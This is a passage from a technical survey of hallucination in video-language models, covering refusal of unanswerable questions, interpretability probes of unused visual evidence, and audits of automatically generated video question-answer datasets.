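Here C is the number of correct refusals, R the number of all refusals, and U the number of unanswerable questions. Without special training, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 0.00, and LLaVA-Video-72B, which is about ten times larger, scored only 0.02. With 300 unanswerable questions, 0.02 corresponds to about three refusals. LLaVA-Video-7B almost never refused, but it was fairly capable on ordinary questions. It got 38% of the whole test right, and since half of the test was unanswerable, it answered about three-quarters of the ordinary questions correctly.

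Telling the models they could refuse didn't help much either. Yoon and colleagues added an instruction to say if a question was unanswerable and explain why. F1 rose to 0.04 for the 7B model and 0.12 for the 72B model.

Breaking the question into smaller ones worked better. To handle a question about the cat's breed, the model would first answer "Is there a cat in the video?", and a "no" would count as a refusal. This relies on models often answering no when asked directly whether an absent object is present. The method still did clearly worse than training, and it required about four times as many questions and six times the evaluation cost. A model biased toward answering yes could also wrongly say the cat is there and then accept the false premise.

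### What training for answerability gained and cost

Yoon and colleagues trained three older 7B models in two ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example replies. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

| Model and training | Discretion | Excessive refusal | Overall accuracy, before and after |
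|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, SFT | 66% | 50% | 24% → 47% |
| Video-LLaVA, DPO | 59% | 14% | 24% → 49% |
| VideoChat2, SFT | 85% | 25% | 22% → 51% |
| VideoChat2, DPO | 71% | 9% | 22% → 54% |
| VLM-RLAIF, SFT | 67% | 10% | 25% → 52% |
| VLM-RLAIF, DPO | 64% | 8% | 25% → 53% |

F1 rose from 0.00 to between 0.61 and 0.68. Video-LLaVA with SFT refused the largest share of answerable questions it had previously got right, at half. DPO made all three models slightly less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, but also less likely to refuse ones they could answer. That is probably better for most uses, since most questions people ask about a video presumably have an answer.

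Some of the refusals gave the wrong reason. VLM-RLAIF with SFT refused 67% of the unanswerable questions, but gave the correct reason for only about 56%. Its reason was correct for 63% of questions about absent objects and 69% of those about absent relations, but only 35% of those about wrong attributes. Yoon and colleagues take this to mean that attributes are inherently harder. The attribute questions may also be less clearly unanswerable. If someone asks what the woman in the blue coat is doing and the only woman wears a red one, many people would describe what she is doing.

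The gains also shrank on new material. Three annotators wrote 100 unanswerable questions about videos from a different collection, and VLM-RLAIF refused 45% of them after SFT and 43% after DPO. The models had therefore partly learned to recognize the kind of question GPT-4 Turbo writes from an altered description, but they had also learned something more general, because without training they recognized almost none.

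### Results for newer models

Most of these scores are for models from 2023 to 2025. *No Place to Hide* tested somewhat newer ones, which still scored far below humans. On its yes/no questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.2%, GPT-5-mini 29.3% and humans 74.3%. These scores presumably require several related answers to be right, since some models scored below 20%, far worse than guessing on single questions. On multiple-choice questions, the F1 scores were 67.3%, 64.8% and 89.2%, in the same order. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored well above GPT-5-mini on the yes/no questions, with 41.7%, but fell behind it on multiple choice. Judging by the human score, about a quarter of the yes/no items seem hard or unclear even for people, perhaps partly because the videos are generated.

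The leading models of late 2026 make far fewer basic errors, at least on still images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam uses text and images, not video. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and four related versions of a question. The best result on this consistency measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

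Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions all right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The top five models also succeeded at least once on every group of related questions, so their failures mostly reflect inconsistency rather than a complete inability to do the task. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

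These figures don't measure how often the best models now hallucinate about videos. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam is harder than a random set of easy questions. They also found false-premise questions among the failures that people shared online after new models came out. This suggests that the problem persisted in models newer than those in the video benchmarks, though it doesn't show how common the problem is.

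Some visual errors also persist when the question is repeated. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photo of horses pulling ploughs with taut chains. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that the chains were slack. Elorian chose this example to illustrate a failure, and it tests inference from a still image rather than questions about absent content. But when three models give the same wrong answer every time, repeating the question or comparing their answers would not expose the mistake.

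## Comparing wrong answers with the evidence inside the model

When a model gets a question about a picture wrong, the visual tokens may lack the information it needed, or the model may not have used information they contain. If a model calls a red traffic light green, for example, the vision encoder may have lost the colour, or the tokens for the light may encode "red" while the language model still answers "green". Fixing the first problem takes a better encoder or more frames, and fixing the second takes a language model that makes better use of the tokens it already has. Researchers read the hidden states behind wrong answers to tell which problem occurred.

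### Internal confidence in real and invented objects

In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024), Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind on still images, using the 7B versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They applied the logit lens to every visual token at every layer and defined the model's *internal confidence* in an object as the highest probability its name reached. This was generally higher for objects in the photo than for objects that weren't.

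They then tested whether internal confidence could separate the real objects in the models' captions from the invented ones. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so guessing gives 0.5. Internal confidence had an AUC of 0.83 for InstructBLIP and 0.68 for LLaVA-1.5, while the probability the model assigned to the object's name when writing the caption had an AUC of only 0.55 and 0.47. The visual tokens held information about which objects were real that the output probabilities barely reflected. Still, for LLaVA-1.5, the invented object had the higher internal confidence in about a third of pairs.

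Jiang and colleagues also tried to edit objects out of the visual tokens. If t is the model's hidden state for the object's name and k is a visual token's hidden state, the edit is

k′ = k − α × (k · t / |t|²) × t

They applied the edit only where k · t was positive. With α = 1, the edit removes the part of k that points along t. For LLaVA they used α = 3.5, which reverses that part and makes it 2.5 times as large, so the edit suppresses the object rather than just erasing it. Editing one object at a time removed 86.0% of the invented objects from LLaVA's captions, but only 6.9% of the real ones.

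This doesn't fit well with the idea that invented objects come purely from the language prior, because the edit changed only the visual tokens. Either a weak trace of the object in those tokens contributed to the hallucination, or the edit was strong enough to outweigh the prior.

Many new hallucinations also seem to have appeared. When Jiang and colleagues edited out all of a photo's invented objects at once, 72.8% of them disappeared from LLaVA's captions. But the total number of invented objects fell only 23%, from 4,372 to 3,348. If both figures count the same things, the captions produced after editing contained more than 2,000 new invented objects.

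### Scoring the evidence for an attribute

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues estimated what share of errors comes from models not using evidence they had encoded. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about 6,074 photos of cluttered scenes, averaging more than 17 objects each. Each question asked for the colour, material or shape of one object and listed the possible answers, such as 11 colours.

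The *VELens* method starts with the logit lens. Suppose the question is "What is the color of the car?" and the right answer is "yellow". For each visual token inside a box around the car, the lens ranks the whole vocabulary. The token's score is the share of other colour words that rank below "yellow". Ten other colours with four spellings each make 40 words, so if 36 of them rank below the highest-ranked spelling of "yellow", the score is 36 / 40 = 0.9. "Yellow" might rank only 5,000th in the vocabulary and still rank above every other colour. Comparing only colour words is useful because the top-ranked words are often punctuation.

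VELens averages the scores inside the box to get one number per layer. A probe combines these numbers to predict whether the tokens contain evidence for "yellow". A separate probe tests for evidence of the car itself. Its most accurate version used attention from the word "car" to the visual tokens. The best pair of probes reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen when tested against the dataset's labels.

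An error counts as unused evidence if both probes detect their targets, and otherwise as missing evidence. Unused evidence accounted for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong, so 1,000 questions would produce about 392 errors, about 331 with unused evidence and 61 with missing evidence.

### The lower bound and its assumption

The probes make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated bounds on the true share. Let u be the share of errors with unused evidence, and n the share in which the probes find no evidence. They then added noise to the object's pixels and ran the probes on the same questions again. If n₋ is the share without detectable evidence after the noise, then

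u ≥ 1 − n / n₋

Suppose the probes find nothing in 20% of errors, and in 80% after noise is added to the images. The noisy images stand in for images whose evidence is truly missing. If the probes find nothing in at least 80% of the truly missing cases, those cases can make up at most 25% of errors, because 80% of 25% is 20%. The lower bound on the share of errors where the evidence is present is therefore 1 − 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.75.

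The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. These imply that the probes found nothing in about 69% of LLaVA's errors and 77% of Qwen's after the noise was added. The upper bound uses images in which everything except the object is blurred. It is not very informative, because the blurring raised LLaVA's detection rate by only about two percentage points.

The lower bound assumes *probe dominance*, which means that the probes find nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as they do on the noisy images. This could fail because the noise damages the whole object, whereas in an ordinary error the model may recognize the object and lose only its colour. A token that encodes "banana" might then lead the probe to detect "yellow" by association, even though the tokens never encoded the colour. If the probes found nothing in only 40% of the truly missing cases,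 the bound in the example would fall to 1 − 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Such associations probably affect few errors, though, because they would usually push the model toward the right answer too.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the estimate

The labels may be a bigger problem. Veikherman and colleagues merged the dataset's many descriptions into a few options, so that "off white" and "silver" count as gray and "octagonal" counts as triangular. A model that calls an off-white wall white is therefore scored as wrong. The probes trained on the same labels and could learn these conventions, but the model had no access to them. Such cases would look the same as ones where the model had the right evidence and didn't use it. The estimates were similar for colour, material and shape, so the odd shape labels alone can't explain the result.

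The researchers also tested whether the models could use the evidence when made to attend more to the object. At every layer, they raised the attention scores from the text to the object's visual tokens, which multiplied the attention weights by about 7.4 before rescaling. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with detectable evidence and 12% of the errors without it, but it also made 4.7% of the right answers wrong. The intervention worked better where evidence was detectable, as expected, but three-quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained. Part of the difference may also arise because objects without detectable evidence are presumably smaller or less clear, and so harder to identify.

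In some of these errors, the model may also use the evidence but give more weight to something else, so "unused" may be the wrong word. In LLaVA, attention from the object's name to the object's own region was almost perfectly distinguishable from attention to the rest of the image, so the model seems to find the right object nearly every time.

All of these questions are about objects that are in the photo, so the 84.4% doesn't measure how models fail on false-premise questions. If a question asks about a car that isn't there, the visual tokens contain no word for the right answer. The evidence would have to be that "car" is weak in every visual token.

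### Reading an absent lamp with the Jacobian lens

A July 2026 blog post, *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, did test absent objects, though on a much smaller scale. LLaVA-1.5-7B received 39 photos without a lamp, each with the question "Is there a lamp in this image?" It answered yes all 39 times, and did the same all 39 times when the lamp was there, so its answers did not indicate whether a photo contained a lamp.

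The blogger then read the visual tokens with the *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had introduced for text models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The logit lens assumes that every layer encodes words in the same way. The Jacobian lens first translates the hidden state with a matrix J:

p = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

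Gurnee and colleagues calculated a separate J for each layer. They measured how a tiny change in the hidden state at that layer changes the final layer's states at the same position and all later ones, then averaged the result over positions and 1,000 texts. The average keeps the words that a state generally makes more likely, now or later, and drops effects specific to one text. If J left every vector unchanged, the formula would be the ordinary logit lens.

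The post gives the median rank of each kind of word among the 32,000 in the vocabulary, with 1 as the strongest:

| Word | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| An object in the photo | 16 | about 11 |
| The absent lamp, named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| An absent object, not named in the question | 430 | 3,142 |

Both lenses give the same order, so the finding doesn't depend on the newer method. In the language model's layers, the visual tokens probably already encode object names in nearly the form that the output layer uses, so J has little to translate. The Jacobian lens made a difference inside CLIP, whose states the language model's output layer can't read directly. A plain projection did no better than chance there, while the Jacobian lens could pick out the right word from 45 candidates, but only after averaging over patches and correcting for words that score high on every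 image.

### Why the model still answered yes

The same photos gave very different results with the question "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?" The model answered correctly 38 times out of 39 with the options in one order and 37 times in the other. Two of the three misses were "Dalmatian" instead of "dog", so only one was a real mistake. The model could therefore use the visual evidence. The post concludes that the yes-bias overwhelms this evidence in the yes/no format. The model's preference for "yes" began to climb around layer 13 and followed almost the same curve whether the object was present or absent.

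This fits the video results from *MESH*, where LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B did much better on object questions with four options than on yes/no questions. But to answer "no" about a lamp, the model needs a threshold below which an object counts as absent. A rank of 111 out of 32,000 is in the top 0.4%, and the medians don't show how much the ranks of present and absent objects overlap. The dog clearly ranks above the lamp in the tokens, but that is weaker than a signal that there is no lamp.

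A more serious problem is that the question came before the image, so the visual tokens could attend to the word "lamp". This probably explains most of the difference between the ranks of 111 and 430, and it may also have made "yes" more likely. If the image came first, as in *Encoded but Unused*, the causal mask would prevent this, and repeating the test in that order would show how much of the effect remains. The sample is also small, so even 39 yeses out of 39 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 93%.

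### Swapping one concept for another

A word can be readable in the hidden states without affecting the answer, so the blogger also edited those states. The Jacobian lens gives each word a direction, and the edit swaps the amounts of two words' directions in a state. If a state contains 5 units of "dog" and 1 of "cat", a full swap leaves 1 of "dog" and 5 of "cat". An edit 1.5 times as strong leaves −1 of "dog" and 7 of "cat".

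After such a swap, LLaVA described a Dalmatian on a field as a "cat with black and white spots standing on grass". Swapping "car" for "plane" also added a sky that wasn't in the photo. Swapping two unrelated words at the same strength had no effect, so the model uses these directions. However, a full exchange only produced a tie between the two objects. The description changed completely at 1.25 to 1.5 times that strength, which may push the states outside their normal range.

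Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the Jacobian lens to models that take both images and text. They found that words such as "photo" and "image" crowd out the object's name when the lens reads visual tokens, so they first subtracted the average state over ordinary photos. They also found that a single concept in an image brings up many words, as when a Canadian flag brings up "Canadian" and "maple" as well as "Canada". They therefore edited whole sets of words, and report that this can change answers that take more than one step, such as naming the capital of the country whose flag is shown.

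Huang and Wang also followed a model through its training on images and text. Concepts became readable early, but the model did not reliably bring out the one the question asked about until later. This somewhat supports the idea that a model can encode evidence before it learns to use it.

### Tests that set the picture against the prior

Some studies alter the image so that the language prior gives the wrong answer. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten models objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Probes could read the colour shown from the hidden states about equally well whether the model favoured "blue" or "yellow". The strength of a model's colour encoding predicted its answer barely better than chance (AUC 0.528). The seven smaller models still favoured the colour shown over the usual one in 58% to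 96% of cases.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that the gap between the two words' scores at the final layer predicts which models succeed, with a correlation of 0.847. This result is nearly true by definition, because they counted a success whenever the true colour scored higher at that layer.

*To See or To Please* (2026) comes closer to testing absent content. It replaced images with blank ones, which a probe on the hidden states could identify at least 99% of the time. The model still made up an answer in 28.1% of the pairs. This is good evidence that a model can register missing content and answer anyway, but a blank image is much easier to detect than the absence of a lamp in a living room.

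*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) found that probes on the vision encoders of six models could often detect changes to an image that didn't change the model's answer. This is weaker evidence, since detecting a change doesn't show that the change mattered to the question.

For object presence, *See, Think, Use* (2026) instead found that the models' answers followed their own perception. It asks the same question about two versions of an image, so the effect of the language prior cancels out. But it measures perception from the model's outputs, not its hidden states. If a yes-bias affects both the reported perception and the final answer, they would agree even when both are wrong. The result may therefore be compatible with the lamp experiment.

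### What carries over to video

Frame sampling can remove the evidence before the video is turned into tokens, so the shares of errors measured on still images don't apply to video. Eight evenly spaced frames from a 30-second clip catch a one-second event about 27% of the time, so the model would have a useful frame for about 270 out of 1,000 questions about such events. If it gets 40% of those wrong, and 84% of these errors come from unused evidence, as in LLaVA-1.6, then about 91 errors come from unused evidence and 17 from missing evidence. If the model guesses on the other 730 questions and gets half of them wrong, it adds 365 errors from missing evidence. Unused evidence would then explain 91 of 473 errors, or about 19%.

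*NOAH* (2025) found that when LLaVA-NeXT-Video and mPLUG-Owl3 received more frames, they made fewer errors that came from relying on what would fit the story.

The encoder can also lose information about time. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026), a probe on the video encoder InternVideo2 classified videos as playing forwards or backwards with 81.1% accuracy after the encoder's first training stage. After the second stage, accuracy was 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

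*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in another model. Probes recovered the direction of time with 73.1% accuracy from the encoder and 66% to 68% from the language model's early layers, but only 51% to 53% from its late layers. The study concludes that the language model discards the information, but the late-layer probes read only the last visual token. The information may have moved to the question's tokens by then, as Shi and colleagues' results suggest for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Probing those tokens in the late layers would show whether the information had disappeared.

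Kim and colleagues traced video errors to the language model's early representation of the video. This seems to conflict with the finding that a large share of the evidence in still images goes unused, but the type of question probably explains much of the difference. A single patch can show that a car is yellow, but the model may never encode the order of events, even when each frame's tokens are accurate. VELens cannot score that kind of evidence.

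*STEAR* (2026) places the critical point somewhat later. It found that a video model's match with the relevant visual evidence peaks in the middle layers, and that the influence of language rises again in the late layers.

Internal confidence is the highest reading over all visual tokens, so it tends to rise with the number of tokens even when the object isn't there. Suppose each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false reading of "lamp". A still image with 576 tokens would then produce at least one false reading 5.6% of the time, and a LLaVA-Video input with 10,816 tokens would do so 66% of the time. Neighbouring patches and frames are far from independent, so the real increase would be smaller, but a threshold chosen on still images would probably still count too many absent objects as present in video. If the language model's answers depend on the visual tokens in a similar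 way, this could partly explain why LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B did worse on yes/no questions about objects when given more frames.

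## Auditing automatically generated questions and answers

Models may learn to treat absent objects as present partly from their training data. Developers want far more question-answer pairs about video than people can write, so they usually generate them in three steps. First, a model describes the clip, or a speech recognizer transcribes its sound. A language model then writes questions and answers from that text. Finally, automatic filters remove pairs that look bad.

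Many of these filters, like the question writer, never receive the video. An audit that compares question-answer pairs only with captions can show that the writer followed the captions, but it can't find mistakes in the captions themselves, so a pair can pass and still be wrong about the video.

### Four ways to invent a cat

Suppose a 40-second clip shows a woman watering plants on a balcony. The finished dataset contains the question "What does the cat knock over?" with the answer "A flowerpot", but the clip has no cat. The pair could have arisen in several ways:

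| What went wrong | Does the caption mention a cat? | Would a check against the caption catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The captioning model mistook a grey cloth for a cat | Yes | No |
| The wind blew the pot over between two sampled frames, and the captioning model made up a cat to explain it | Yes | No |
| The caption mentioned a broken pot and a cat bed, and the question writer's language prior added the cat | No | Yes |
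| A real cat knocked the pot over at the start, but the developers later cut the clip to its last 30 seconds | Yes, correctly | No |

*Audio-centric Video Understanding Benchmark without Text Shortcut* (2025) gives an example of a faulty question generated by Gemini. The question was how many times a phone vibrates in a video, with 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the options and 1 as the given answer. The phone never vibrates, so none of the options is right. Human reviewers watched the videos and changed about 40% of the 11,742 question-answer pairs Gemini had generated, though some changes were only minor rephrasing.

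### LLaVA-Video-178K

The training set for LLaVA-Video shows how a large pipeline works. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-Video*, collected 178,510 videos of up to three minutes and had GPT-4o describe them at one frame per second. The descriptions build up over time:

- Every 10 seconds, GPT-4o describes the new frames, with its recent descriptions as context.
- Every 30 seconds, it summarizes the story so far from its last three descriptions and its previous summary.
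- At the end, it describes the whole video from the latest summary and any descriptions that the summary doesn't cover.

The context keeps the story connected, but it can also carry a mistake forward. If GPT-4o wrongly describes a cat in the first 10 seconds, the new frames used for the next description might correct the error. The summaries are generated only from text, so there are no frames to correct it.

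GPT-4o then receives the final description and writes at most one question-answer pair for each of 16 question types, such as counts, causes and the order of events. This produced about 960,000 open-ended and 196,000 multiple-choice questions. One filter removes duplicates, and another removes pairs whose answer begins with a phrase like "does not mention" or "does not show". Neither filter compares a pair with the video.

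Removing those answers usefully gets rid of questions that the description can't support, but it also removes examples of a model declining to answer. The lack of such examples may be one reason LLaVA-Video-7B almost never refused an unanswerable question when Yoon and colleagues tested it.

Zhang and colleagues chose one frame per second because they think sparser sampling causes hallucination. Their example is ShareGPT4Video, an earlier dataset that averages 0.15 frames per second and sometimes uses only two frames from a 30-second video. In their view, so few frames are enough to describe the overall scene but not detailed movements, so a captioning model that has to give details will make some up. This is plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

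One of their comparison figures also looks wrong. They list another dataset, LLaVA-Hound, at 0.008 frames per second, with 10 frames from each video. But their totals for it, 900,000 videos and about 3,000 hours, imply that the average video lasts 12 seconds, so 10 frames would be about 0.8 per second, roughly a hundred times the listed rate.

Dense captions can also lead to questions about events missing from the frames the model receives. LLaVA-Video trains on at most 64 frames per video, while GPT-4o's descriptions of a three-minute video draw on about 180. In a video of that length, the 64 frames are 2.8 seconds apart, so a one-second event has only about a 36% chance of appearing in them. The answer to a question about that event could be true of the video but unsupported by the model's input, and training on it could reward guessing. This affects only the longer videos, since the average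 length is about 40 seconds.

### How often captions are wrong

Caption errors are still common in recent models. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026), people corrected the captions that six models wrote for 172 clips. They changed 27.3% of the captions by Qwen3.8-Max, the lowest share of the six, 41.3% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 45.9% of those by Qwen3.8-27B. Factual errors were the most common kind for every model.

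Most captions contain far more correct details than wrong ones. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) audited 1,036 Gemini 2.5 Pro descriptions of short dramas. Annotators marked at least one error in 75.6% of them, but the marked passages made up only 4.11% of the tokens. The paper concludes that the noise is limited and localized. That seems fair for a caption as a whole, but a question usually depends on one or two details and is useless if those are wrong.

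Suppose a caption contains 40 details, two of them wrong, and a language model writes six questions about six different details. If it picks the details at random, the chance that at least one question is about a wrong detail is

1 − (34 × 33) / (40 × 39) = 28%

So a caption that is 95% accurate would produce a bad question more than a quarter of the time. The rate could be higher for the dramas, because most of the errors were about the characters' identities and roles, which are natural things to ask about.

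*VoCap* (2025) reports a check of 50 objects from 50 videos in an automatically captioned dataset. The captions had the wrong kind of object in 12% of cases, wrong properties in about 12% and wrong actions in about 15%. Some of the mistakes were small, such as "sock" for "shoe", and the percentages are rough because only 50 objects were checked.

Captions written by people aren't always reliable either. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) shows errors in eight datasets, including ShareGPT4Video and two whose captions people wrote, MSR-VTT and ActivityNet Captions.

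### Blind filtering

*Blind filtering* removes questions that a model can answer without seeing the video. For *InstructionBench*, Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used it on questions that GPT-4 had written about instructional videos, such as cooking and bicycle repair. They gave each question to GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 without the video or any description of it, and removed the question if any of the three answered correctly. This eliminated 11% to 31% of the question-answer pairs.

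*Watch Before You Answer* (2026) applied the same idea to a training set of 263,071 questions, more than half of them about still images. It kept the 181,710 questions (69.1%) that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer from the text alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about 15% of these correctly, or roughly 27,000, also from the text alone. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, as were some of the GPT-5-mini answers that led to a question's removal.

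Blind filtering reduces the influence of the language prior, but it doesn't test whether a question-answer pair is true of the video. It may even raise the share of false pairs. The filter would remove the question about the cat only if a model guessed "a flowerpot". If 50 of 1,000 pairs are false, and the filter removes 30% of the sound pairs but only 10% of the false ones, 665 sound pairs and 45 false ones remain, so the false share rises from 5% to 6.3%. The share could instead fall if the false answers came from the writer's language prior, because another language model might well make the same guesses, and the filter would then remove those pairs.

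*CaptionQA* (2025), a benchmark on still images, checks separately for questions that can be answered without the image and questions that the image doesn't support. It first gives each question to a text-only model 10 times, with the options in a different order each time, and removes those that the model answers correctly more often than chance. Two vision-language models then look for unsupported questions. After these checks, question accuracy was 95% to 100% across four subject areas.

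### Checking pairs against a description

Wei and colleagues also used a filter for hallucinated questions. GPT-4 had written the question-answer pairs from people's notes on the steps in each video. Three AI assistants judged whether each question was related to the notes, and the researchers removed the pair if a majority judged that it wasn't. This removed 3% to 31% of the pairs. Other filters removed questions that all three assistants failed to answer from the notes (6% to 14%) and pairs with vague or incomplete answers (11% to 37%).

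None of these filters uses the frames. The vote should catch a cat that GPT-4 adds and the notes don't mention, but if the notes wrongly mention a cat, a question about it will look relevant. Such errors are presumably rarer when people write the notes, but the filters don't measure how rare.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took more care with the text in *EG-VQA*. Annotators first checked the existing descriptions of 2,067 videos against the videos and corrected the wording and timing. GPT-4o then wrote question-answer pairs from the corrected descriptions. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored every pair out of 30 for the question, the answer and the supporting evidence, with 25 as the pass mark. When the two models disagreed, a person decided.

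Using models from different families makes them less likely to miss the same errors. If each missed 20% of the details the writer invented, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 4%. But both models received the same descriptions, without the video. If a description contained a false detail, both would probably accept a question about it, and no person would review the question and answer.

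Descriptions can also mislead by leaving things out. One of the videos is an 88-second guide to making a lemon battery, and its descriptions begin at 30 seconds with "Roll the lemons". If GPT-4o asked what the person does first, the answer "rolls the lemons" would match the descriptions, but it would be wrong if the person did something else in the first 30 seconds, such as laying out the wires.

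Huang and colleagues then had people watch the videos for a sample of 1,000 pairs that had passed the screening. These reviewers found 932 valid, made small corrections to 24 and removed 44, or 4.4%. The benchmark has 11,838 pairs, so at the same rate about 480 bad pairs would remain among those nobody audited. Allowing for sampling error, the number is probably between about 340 and 620.

The 44 pairs include questions that can't be answered from the video, wrong answers and evidence that doesn't justify the answer. Huang and colleagues don't say how many had each fault, so the share of false-premise questions within the 4.4% is unknown. People had already corrected the descriptions, so pairs generated from uncorrected model captions would probably have a higher fault rate.

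### Checking pairs against the video

Another approach is to have people check the facts before any questions are generated. In *GAMEPLAYQA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro propose 3,632 labels for actions, objects and events in video games. Annotators accepted 26.2% of the labels unchanged, edited 42.7% and deleted 31.1%. They may have deleted some for reasons other than hallucination, but a pipeline that used the labels unchecked would have based questions on many that people rejected.

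A program then put the verified labels into question templates, so no language model could add things the video doesn't show at that stage, except during an optional rewording step. The researchers also used blind filtering, giving each question to Gemini 3 Flash three times without the video. People checked 120 questions and found about 10 (8%) faulty, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 15%.

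This doesn't mean that GameplayQA has more hallucinated questions than EG-VQA. The faults Wang and colleagues mention are options that were too similar and events with the wrong start or end times. When two options are too similar, both can be correct without the question assuming anything false.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025) generated questions directly from video frames. The task in *NeMo* is to find a short scene within a montage of clips from similar footage. GPT-4o received frames of the scene, with one object boxed, and wrote a description of the object and a question about the scene. It then checked its own work and rejected about 32% of the pairs. Some descriptions fitted more than one object, some gave the wrong colour, and others depended on subtitles.

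People still had to change 17.5% of the automatically generated questions, compared with 9% of questions written by people. Hu and colleagues call this near-human quality, but the correction rate is roughly twice as high. Self-verification removes many bad pairs, but a model that misread a colour when it wrote the question may misread it again when it checks the answer.

In *AURA*, Lu, Bo and colleagues (2026) address the problem of cut clips. AURA, an assistant for live video, keeps only about the last 30 seconds of frames, along with the text of some earlier questions and answers. To create its training data, a model writes question-answer pairs with timestamps and checks them against the video up to the moment of the answer. The researchers then cut each example to the 30-second window, so if a cat appeared at second 5 and the answer about it comes at second 50, the cat is no longer in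 the frames.

They therefore check every example again after the cut and keep it only if the remaining frames and conversation support the answer. They argue that training on unsupported answers could lead the model to generate claims without visual evidence. They don't report how many examples this check removed, so we don't know how common the problem was.

| Dataset | What the question writer receives | Automatic check of the facts | Errors found later by people |
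|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-178K | Description by GPT-4o | None | Not reported |
| InstructionBench | People's notes on the steps | Three models, using the notes | Not reported |
| EG-VQA | Descriptions that people corrected | Two models, using the descriptions | 4.4% of 1,000 pairs removed, 2.4% corrected |
| GameplayQA | Labels that people checked | None after the labels | 8% of 120 questions faulty |
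| NeMo | Frames | The model that wrote the questions | 17.5% of questions changed |
| AURA | Video and scene descriptions | A model with the video, before and after the cut | Not reported |

The last column can't be used to rank the datasets, because the reviewers looked for different faults. The share of pairs that a filter rejects is even harder to interpret. If a filter removes 30%, it might be strict, or many of the pairs might have been bad.

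### A pipeline that uses only the sound

*Automated Video-to-QA Pipeline* (Chauhan, Singh and Mishra, November 2026) is an extreme case. The pipeline downloads a YouTube video, keeps only the audio and transcribes it with the speech recognizer Whisper. Llama-3.1-8B then writes five question-answer pairs from each chunk of the transcript. The same model receives the chunk and each question again, and outputs yes or no on whether the text alone is enough to answer it. Pairs that get a yes count as high quality and go into a dataset for training the same model further.

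When the model checks a pair, it receives the question but not the answer, so a good question with a wrong answer can pass. The transcript can also disagree with the picture. If a teacher says "click the blue button" and then clicks a green one, the pair "Which button does the teacher click?" and "The blue one" would match the transcript but be wrong about the video. This may rarely matter for a lecture in which everything important is spoken, but much of the content of a coding tutorial may be visible only on the screen.

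Chauhan and colleagues say the check significantly reduces hallucinations and that most of the rejected questions were too generic or contained invented details, but they don't report how many questions the model rejected. They also had people rate 25 question-answer pairs for relevance and factual accuracy, but they don't give the scores. The paper therefore has no usable figure for how well the check works, even against the transcript.

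### What unsupported pairs do to a model

Training on unsupported pairs probably makes a model hallucinate more, but the evidence for this is weak. In AURA's training data, only the last answer in each example is sure to have its evidence after the cut, so Lu and colleagues train the model only on that answer. When they trained on all the answers instead, the model's average score on the OmniMMI benchmark fell from 25.4% to 16.4%.

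The 9-point drop can't be attributed to unsupported answers alone, because the comparison also changed how training weighted silence. AURA has to stay silent most of the time, and its normal training method gives less weight to the many silent moments. Without that weighting, the model became silent at every step of one of the five tasks, and its score there fell from 37.5% to 0%. That task accounts for 7.5 of the 9 points lost. The other four account for only 1.5, and the silence may explain some of that too.

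Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their own question-answer pairs, and its accuracy with the video rose from 28.0% to 42.7%, counting partly correct answers as half correct. Its accuracy also rose from 4.4% to 9.6% without the video, and from 2.0% to 6.8% with an unrelated video, so the model also got better at guessing answers from the language prior. The gain without the video was about a third as large as the gain with it, although the two gains may come from different questions.

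The training method also treats the descriptions as the truth. A language model grades each answer and marks it down for anything the descriptions don't support. If the model being trained correctly mentions a red bowl, but the description includes only the word "bowl", the answer could lose credit. This grading might make the model more cautious about unsupported details, but it might also train it to ignore what is in the video and write what an annotator would have written.

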